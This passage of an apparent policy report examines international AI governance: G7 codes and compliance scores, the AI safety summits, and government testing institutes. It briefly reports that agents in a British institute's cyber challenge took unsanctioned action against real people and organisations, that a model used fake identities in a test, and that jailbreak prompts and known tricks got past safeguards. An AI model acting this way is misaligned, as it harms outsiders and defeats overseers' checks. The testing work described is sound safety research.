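A group's share of compute depends mostly on whether the United States is in it. Without the United States, the G7 would have at most 18 per cent of compute. The Paris statement had more than twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration but covered far less compute, because the United States refused to sign. A group's share of population depends similarly on whether it includes India and China, which together have 35 per cent of the world's people.

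Three of the groups include most of humanity and nearly all AI compute: the Bletchley signatories, the G20 and, very probably, the New Delhi signatories. None of them has imposed binding limits on AI companies. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations created no legal duties, and the G20 text on AI safety that Britain wants is still a proposal. Barrett's work on treaties suggests that governments join more readily when an agreement requires little of them.

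Members of a group cannot necessarily direct the compute in one another's territory. Canada, for example, gains no authority over data centres in Virginia by belonging to the G7. If the United States chose not to act, the other six governments would have to rely on persuasion, or on the leverage they have from their own markets and their part of the supply chain.

A coalition of the US and China would have the fewest governments to persuade and nearly all the AI capability. It would leave out 79 per cent of the world's people, who live in countries with 18 per cent of the compute.

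### A map of fifteen governance bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the membership rules of fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements with what each one is for, mainly to see where an organisation proposed by China would fit. Three of the five authors work at Tsinghua University's Department of Industrial Engineering in Beijing, and a fourth works at the university's School of Social Sciences.

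They gave each case a breadth score, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. They also read its founding documents and scored its emphasis on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the principles go into an index of orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The G7 scores −1.5 on orientation and 0.30 on breadth. A body that fully emphasised rights and safety, gave half weight to openness and ignored the other two would have the same orientation score (0.5 − 2 = −1.5), though the G7 may have reached it by another combination. The Bletchley summit scores −1.0 on orientation and 0.60 on breadth, and the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel each score 0 on orientation and 1 on breadth. The BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, India and Brazil, scores +2.0 on orientation and 0.40 on breadth for its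 statement on AI.

Guey and colleagues found that groups that select members by shared values also tend to emphasise rights and safety. None of the eight Western and like-minded groups made development a central goal, while six of the other seven did. Only China's proposed organisation and an earlier Chinese initiative combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

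The index is biased towards sovereignty and development because it adds three principles and subtracts only two. A body that fully emphasised all five, including rights and safety, would still score +1. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which combines human rights with development, also scores +1.0. The bias hardly affects the comparison between the G7 and BRICS, whose scores are far apart, but it makes scores near the middle less reliable.

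Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently, and they have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree. They chose the two axes from theory rather than deriving them from the data. They coded China's proposal from its stated intentions, which may differ from what the organisation becomes. Their fifteen cases were selected from more than a hundred bodies in an earlier inventory.

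The breadth score is also a poor measure of how many people a body covers. BRICS and the Council of Europe's AI convention both score 0.40, although the BRICS countries have nearly half of the world's population. The map's fifteen cases leave out Pax Silica and the US-China dialogue, two of the groups with the most power over compute.

### Covering people and representing them

A group covers a population when the governments of those people belong to it, and population shares measure only this coverage. Representing those people also requires someone to act on their behalf, with their authority, and to answer to them for the results.

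Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, so its 238 million people count towards the signatories' 60 per cent of the world's population. Signing committed Nigeria only to that text and did not authorise Britain or the United States to make later decisions for Nigerians.

A government can also be only weakly accountable to its own people. China adds 17 percentage points to the share of humanity held by any group that includes it, but its people cannot vote their government out in a competitive national election. Voters in democracies can remove their governments, though AI policy has decided few elections. The UN has the same problem, since it admits both democracies and dictatorships.

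The G20 represents most of the world's people but distributes its seats unevenly. Its 19 member countries have 58 per cent of the world's population. Adding the rest of the EU and the African Union raises the figure to 79 per cent, mostly because of Africa's 1.5 billion people. The African Union's 55 member states share one seat, and only South Africa also has its own. France, with 67 million people, has its own seat and a share in the EU's.

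A shared seat can still provide real representation. African Union members elect a chair each year and can agree on positions for the chair to defend, so Nigeria has some influence over what Africa's delegate says about AI but none over what the G7 says.

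## How the G7 writes rules and checks them

The G7's main rules for AI developers are in a voluntary code of conduct. The member governments wrote it in 2023 with the EU, which also takes part in the G7. Companies can choose to report on how they apply it, and governments outside the G7 can endorse it. The G7 calls this arrangement the Hiroshima AI Process.

### From the leaders' decision to the code

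In May 2023 G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. Kirton (2025), of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, reproduces the instruction in *G7 AI Governance*. The leaders also wanted the group to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that Canada and France had promoted.

By October the group had produced a list of guiding principles for organisations working with advanced AI, and the code, which gives developers more specific instructions on the same subjects. In December the ministers endorsed both texts, along with an OECD background study and plans for joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), the final list has 12 principles, and the code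 covers all of them except the twelfth, which concerns the responsible use of AI.

In the code, the governments ask developers to test their systems for risks, publish the systems' limitations and protect their models against theft. They did not set a level of capability at which a developer must stop, or appoint anyone to inspect the laboratories. Lawyers call such guidance soft law because it has no legal force unless a government writes it into legislation.

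The G7 describes the principles as living documents, so its governments can revise them as the technology changes. Other states have no vote on the revisions.

At first the G7 had no way to check whether companies applied the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, its digital working group asked the OECD to develop one, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire and opened it to all organisations on 7 February 2025.

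### What the companies report

CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists seven subjects in the original questionnaire: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers on its website and encourages companies to update them every year. In May 2026 it launched a second version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for organisations that build models, those that build applications and those that only use AI (OECD, 2026).

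On the page that lists the reports, the OECD warns that it publishes them without reviewing or verifying them, and that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. The process has no penalty for companies that exaggerate their safety testing or send no report, though those that send nothing do not appear on the list.

By 30 November 2026 organisations had filed 60 reports, 25 in the first round and 35 in the second. In the second round, ten reports came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States, four from Canada, one from Germany and only five from outside the G7. No British or Italian organisation has filed in either round. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported both times, but Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and every Chinese developer have yet to report.

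The number of reports is a poor guide to how much of frontier AI the process covers. The second round includes reports from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. For anyone worried about the control of advanced AI, one detailed report from OpenAI is more useful than dozens of these. Promises to report are not very reliable either. When the second version came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, but six months later more than half of them, including Mistral, had not done so.

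*How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) studies the first 20 reports. The reports varied widely, which *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes partly to how little structure the questionnaire had. This makes them hard to compare. For example, two companies may both write that outside experts test their models before release, even if one gives the experts three months and full access and the other gives them an afternoon. A reader can tell the difference only if both companies volunteer how the testing was done, and even then has to trust that the details are accurate.

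The second version is more structured, which should make the new reports easier to compare, but it does not address verification. Hersey also notes that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the good practice in the reports may therefore be due more to binding EU law than to the G7's voluntary code.

### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024, about six months after the G7 settled the code. The group began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the ministry's list for August 2026 has 69 countries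 and the EU.

A government that joins the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group declares its support for the spirit of the process but takes on no duty to regulate its companies or make them report. Members carry out the action plan the group adopted in 2026 "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The growth in membership shows that many governments are comfortable with the G7's principles, but joining requires very little of them.

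### How the compliance scores work

Supporters of the G7 often point out that its members keep their promises. The evidence comes mainly from the G7 Research Group, which selects some of the commitments from each summit and examines what each member did about them. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers average the scores and convert them to a percentage:

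percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

If four of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) comply fully and the other four partly, the average is 0.5, which converts to 75 per cent. If all eight comply only partly, the result is 50 per cent. A score of 75 per cent therefore does not mean members carried out three-quarters of what they promised.

Kirton has published several figures for AI, including two in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026). They cover different sets of commitments.

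| Commitments covered | All members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI and quantum computing, 2018 and 2025 summits | 74% | 76% |
| AI, quantum and digital, 2025 summit | 91% | 84% |
| Four AI commitments, 2018 to 2023 summits | 92% | Not given |
| All subjects, all summits | 78% | Not given |

The figures are hard to reconcile. By December 2025 the group had assessed only one AI commitment from 2018, and members had scored 75 per cent on it. No average of 75 and 91 can be 74, so the first figure must be based on a different selection of commitments. The 92 per cent figure is based on very few commitments. Kirton counted 127 summit commitments on AI, including those on quantum computing from 2025, and the group had assessed four of them.

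The wording of the commitments matters more than these inconsistencies. The 2018 commitment was to promote training for workers who might lose out from new technology. In 2019 the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" to share research on AI, and members scored 100 per cent. In 2021 they promised to "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to the technology, and members scored 94 per cent. A government could keep all three promises without any AI company changing how it builds or releases a model.

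The 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, had a similar emphasis. By Kirton's count, only eight of the 47 commitments in its AI statement acknowledged any risks, compared with 21 of the 24 AI commitments from 2018. The summit's main projects were meant to speed up the use of AI by governments and small businesses. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that the safety of frontier models was mostly absent from the discussions. The summit's score of 91 per cent is good evidence that governments kept their promises, but most of those promises had little to do with keeping AI under control.

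Barrett's point that states mostly keep treaties that require little of them applies here too. The scores would be more informative about control if the G7 had promised something difficult, such as keeping a model off the market until it passed a common test.

### The Évian summit

The G7 leaders came closer to discussing that kind of promise at their June 2026 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Their last session was a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Kirton, G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with business executives only once before. Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reported that the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, days after the US government had made Anthropic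 suspend two of its own.

#### What the executives proposed

Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that both men called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, and that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

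Altman described a broader body. Newsday quotes him asking for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and a place for countries to cooperate. Globally accepted standards would presumably need China's agreement, and an American-led body for democracies would be unlikely to get it.

The companies had commercial reasons for wanting common rules. A developer that sells the same model in every G7 country would rather pass one set of tests than a separate set in each. Governments also benefit if common rules stop companies from playing one regulator off against another. But given their commercial reasons, the companies would probably be satisfied with any common rules, even weak ones.

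#### What the leaders signed

The leaders published nine documents with 182 commitments, on subjects from critical minerals to Ebola, according to *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026). None of the documents was devoted to AI.

The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) says that science and policymaking benefit from shared data and from "impartial evaluations and common standards" for AI models, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders promised to support research and evaluations for that purpose. They did not agree to test frontier models together for their ability to carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. Some accounts of the summit make the agreement sound broader. For example, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) says that every leader agreed to share data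 and to use impartial evaluations and common standards when assessing AI models.

The leaders did mention frontier AI in another text, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks further, and the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information, "as appropriate". Both requests are reasonable first steps, but neither requires developers to do anything.

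#### The Brookings reply

*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends that the leaders accept the executives' proposal with two changes. Governments and civil society should help set the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and companies that ignore the standards should face consequences.

Brookings distinguishes technical standards from behavioural ones. Technical standards usually deal with how products work, such as how an AI model connects to other software, and companies already write many of them themselves. Behavioural standards would cover how companies treat others, such as whether they let competitors use their infrastructure and whether they submit to audits of their conduct. A process limited to technical standards would spare companies from having to follow different rules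 in each country, while letting governments appear to be doing something.

Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force as a model of enforcement. The G7 set it up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and its standards work because a blacklisted country has trouble in the financial markets. An AI equivalent would need a similar source of pressure, perhaps a rule that only models passing the common tests can be sold in G7 countries. The United States would have to agree to apply such a rule to its own companies.

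Public seats and enforcement would fix weaknesses in the executives' plan, but they would not be enough to control dangerous AI. Most of the behavioural standards that Brookings describes concern competition and market access. A company could meet all of them and still train a system it could not control. The standards would also need to cover testing before release and the conditions under which a developer has to stop.

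### What has happened since

Over the next five months the G7 governments discussed several new arrangements without settling on one. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. In October the finance ministers planned exercises to rehearse their response to AI risks in the financial sector but set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

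The digital ministers met online on 20 October. The French chair's statement, which 春夏冬 describes in detail, goes further than anything the leaders signed at Évian. It covers loss of control as well as misuse. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, and the chair called for coordinated sharing of information about risks and incidents.

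The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, including in an emergency. The G7 divides that work among four groups on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. A senior group could make it easier to respond to an incident that affects all four areas. It is still only an option, and the chair's statement relies on voluntary cooperation with developers.

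A different group of countries made the most specific promises. On 9 November, France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would address the difficulty of comparing the Hiroshima reports. They also called for independent third-party evaluation.

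Only two G7 countries were among the first signatories. The United States was not one of them, although several of its leading companies were. The framework could still work without the US government if those companies keep their promises, but the six governments have no legal power over the laboratories in California. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

### Arguments for and against the G7

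The best evidence for the G7 is how quickly it produced the code. It took about five months from the leaders' decision, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN, because a voluntary code is much easier to write than a treaty. But a voluntary code can still be useful early on, when nobody knows which rules will work. The G7 could publish a first version for companies to try while governments prepared binding laws.

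Another argument is that the members can turn common principles into compatible laws. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared AI regulation across the G7 and found it highly compatible with the code. They argue that this matters because most companies developing advanced AI are headquartered in member countries, and compatible rules would save them from repeating work for each regulator.

The policies are compatible with the code partly because the governments based it on approaches they were already considering at home. The policies have also changed since the comparison, which included a proposed Canadian AI law that lapsed in January 2025 before parliament had passed it. Governments that disagree about how strictly to regulate can also endorse the same general principle and apply it in very different ways.

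The code has also served as a template for other countries. Callegari and Alaamer argue in *Diverging paths to AI governance* that it gives governments without AI regulators a way to adopt shared principles before they write laws. They report that the code has supported work on an AI roadmap by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A small government with few specialists may be much better off borrowing a ready-made text than having none.

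The same article raises the main objection to this, which is that many developing countries risk "being shaped by external standards rather than defining their own". The code was already finished when the Friends Group began, so countries that wanted different priorities could only decline to join, or accept it and hope for a later revision. The code also lacks thresholds, inspections and penalties, and a government that copies it copies those omissions.

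China's absence also limits the G7. The G7 countries have most of the world's AI compute, so they could regulate much of frontier AI without China if the United States agreed to binding rules. But rules that leave out Chinese laboratories can't fully protect against dangers that a single developer could cause, however well the G7 enforces them. Defenders of the G7 reply that democracies can agree more easily among themselves and negotiate with China later. That is plausible, but the G7 has been working on AI since 2018 and its members have yet to agree on binding rules.

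The October meeting shows that the G7 now includes guests in discussions of some topics but not others. The French hosts invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the session on protecting young people online. Only the G7 members and the OECD attended the session on AI security.

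## What the AI summits and government testing institutes can do

The AI summits began with the danger that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, which the G7 has mostly left aside. They also included many countries besides the rich democracies. In 2023, 28 countries endorsed the first declaration, and in 2026, 90 endorsed the fourth, but by then the text no longer mentioned severe risk. The summits' more practical result is a group of government institutes that test AI models. These institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees and the developer's government does not object.

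### From severe risk to adoption

Britain called the Bletchley summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). The countries that signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirmed in its opening lines that AI should be safe "for the good of all". They also warned that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

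On the second day of the first summit, a smaller group than the one that had issued the warning agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list does not include China, which had signed the declaration the day before, or any African or Latin American country.

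In May 2024, South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul, and kept this division. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration and agreed to connect their testing institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign. The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, but that summit produced no agreed thresholds.

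France, which hosted that summit in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, gave more time to investment, jobs, energy use and public access to AI. The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. Anthropic also wanted more attention to security risks and called the summit a "missed opportunity".

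The United States was willing to sign again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). An official release first counted 88 endorsements, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) counted 91. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States, China, Britain and Russia.

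The declaration they endorsed requires almost nothing of them. Its signatories "take note" of a charter on sharing AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects and several other initiatives, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. The closest it comes is a section on secure and trusted AI, in which the governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry measures and "appropriate policy frameworks".

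| Summit | Endorsed the main text | United States | China | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To work with governments on testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Yes | No | To publish safety frameworks and keep to them |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 60 | No | Yes | The Seoul frameworks fell due |
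| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | To publish data on AI use and test in more languages |

Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that companies at the summit voluntarily committed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that current tests neglect. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors but left both out of the official outcome. India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years.

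### What became of the Seoul commitments

The most demanding promises at any of the summits came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original 16 included OpenAI, Google and Meta, but also Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company would look for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. No government had accepted a comparable duty to stop a dangerous project. But the companies chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty under the commitments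 for missing the deadline or ignoring their frameworks.

By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That is a reasonable result for a voluntary promise. METR's list included most of the leading American developers but no Chinese companies.

Publishing a framework is the easier part of the commitment. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from any of the 12 would still score only 52 per cent.

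SaferAI found that companies generally failed to put numbers on the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, although they had agreed to something close to both in Seoul. If a company promises only to take "appropriate measures" when a model becomes dangerous, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken that promise.

The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers in December 2025 on a wider set of questions, including their treatment of whistleblowers and the harm their current products do. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities. The graders can only assess what companies disclose. They also want stricter rules and may mark harshly, but a more generous grader would have found the same thresholds missing.

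A company can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose framework had received SaferAI's highest score, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. This is the free-rider problem again, and it is hard to see how individual companies' promises could solve it.

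The Seoul commitments did give lawmakers a model. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for those that don't. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law, calls for a similar document. Because most of the leading American laboratories are in California, the state's law may have done more to make the commitments enforceable than the governments that met in Seoul have.

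### The network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. The network that grew out of the Seoul meeting was at first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member.

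In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name fits a narrower purpose, as members now concentrate on how to measure what AI systems do and leave open how much danger is too much. This makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to stay in the group, but it also means the network has no common position on when a test result should stop a release.

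The network had run three joint testing exercises by the end of 2025:

- In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They looked at its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text it had been given. The exercise was mainly a rehearsal for bigger ones.
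- In the second, which Singapore led, the members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, some asking for help with crimes and others trying to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model then judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the AI judge.
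- In the third, the members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and skill at cyberattacks. They concentrated on how to run such tests, because the results depend on choices such as how many attempts an agent gets.

The second exercise shows why a joint test can be better than a national one. A British team working only in English would not have noticed that a safeguard was weaker in Kiswahili, and would have struggled to check an automated judge's ratings in Telugu. But the network did most of this work on models that anyone could download, so it needed nobody's permission. The American institute, which had helped to lead the first exercise, did not take part in the other two.

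Joint tests of unreleased models have involved fewer governments. In late 2024 the American and British institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before their release, for skills that might help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Both companies had volunteered their models. Both institutes also found that known tricks could routinely get past Claude's safeguards.

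Membership of the network gives a government no legal power over developers, though a few members have such powers under their own laws. Since August 2026, for example, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models on the European market and fine companies that refuse. That power is most useful once a model is on sale, and much harder to use against a company that is still deciding whether to release a model in Europe or that uses it only internally.

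### What a tester needs

The British institute's work suggests that a serious test requires early access and enough time. If the institute gets a model only after release, it can still warn the public, but criminals and hostile governments may already be using the model. Testers can run a set of exam-style questions in hours, but they may need weeks to find out whether an agent can break into a well-defended network, because they have to build the network and try different ways of improving the agent's performance.

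Testers also need a different version of the model from the one customers get, because a model with its safety filters on may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write. Users often find ways around filters, and anyone who stole the model could remove them, so testers have to know what the model can do without them. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions", with some filters disabled and access to the open internet.

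Such tests carry risks. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. Critics could reasonably ask why the agents had open internet access, though a more restricted test might have missed this behaviour.

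The institute can report a problem to the developer and to British ministers, but it cannot order a delay. The developer decides whether to give access, which version to provide, how long the testers have, and whether to fix what they find. Large developers have often cooperated, since an outside test can catch mistakes and reassure customers. The arrangement depends on the developer being free to cooperate.

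### The dispute over Britain's early access

In early September 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to the British institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute had recently reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a cyber test, which led to speculation that the two events were connected. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not link it to those findings.

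A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The request covered these models, among others, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

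A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government would naturally want to repair its own systems before more people get access.

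But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so a delay that protects American systems could leave British ones exposed for longer. Withholding models from one allied institute also does little to prevent theft from the companies themselves. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, said AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

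Britain also could not easily judge whether the American review was a good substitute for its own. The US government has expanded its testing, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). But *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House planned to keep its framework for vetting models secret from everyone except selected companies. A foreign government would have to trust that the Americans had looked for the dangers it worried about most.

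The dispute lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access. According to Butcher's summary of that report, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to Reuters' requests for comment. The public evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from one newspaper.

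The British institute is about as well placed as any foreign tester could be. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government AI body in the world, and Britain is one of America's closest allies. But it lost access to at least one important model after a US request that, as far as public reports show, was not a legal order. The companies had good reason to take the request seriously because, according to the Brennan Center, the US government had used its export-control powers in June to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models. A tester in Kenya or Singapore would have had less chance of persuading the US government to change its mind.

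Joint testing of unreleased models therefore depends on the host state's permission. The October reversal restored that permission but did not make it more secure, because the reports mention no treaty or law that would prevent another change of policy. Britain could pass a law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them there, but the institute would still not see a model that a company kept out of the British market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

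Britain has more power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Butcher lists DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the American policy did cover DeepMind, a London laboratory was withholding models from the British government because its owner is American. A British law could require DeepMind to cooperate, but Google might respond by moving its most sensitive work to California.

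### Whether wider summits agreed on less

Judging by the summits, governments seem to agree on less when more of them take part. The political scientist Arild Underdal gave a reason in 1980, in what he called the law of the least ambitious programme. A group that needs everyone's consent can go no further than its least willing member wants. A larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member, so its agreements tend to be weaker.

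The United States has often been the least willing member at these summits, and it would be in almost any useful coalition, large or small. In Paris, the other governments kept language that the United States disliked, and it did not sign. In New Delhi, they won its signature with a text that committed no country to anything. According to Nolan, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech there. A summit of ten countries including the United States would have faced the same objection.

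Two other things changed as the summits grew. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and American policy turned against safety rules. The hosts' priorities also changed, with France and India both wanting investment and wider use of AI. With only four summits, nobody can separate these causes from the effect of size. The best comparison is between Bletchley and the ministers' meeting in Seoul, which had almost the same number of signatories. The ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risk, which was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but China was not among them.

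None of the four declarations created enforceable duties. Severe risk received less attention at the later summits, which still matters because officials and companies prepare for the subjects on the agenda.

Wider participation also drew attention to problems that the smaller groups had neglected. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America often have to use systems trained on Western data that work poorly in local conditions. The New Delhi commitment to test models in more languages addresses part of this problem, and the network's own exercise had already shown that safeguards vary by language. If a model refuses to help with a crime in English but agrees in another language, everyone is at risk, including English speakers.

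Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. Announcing the Geneva meeting, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said it would focus on international law and urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The priorities his government set in August 2026 are more general: prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

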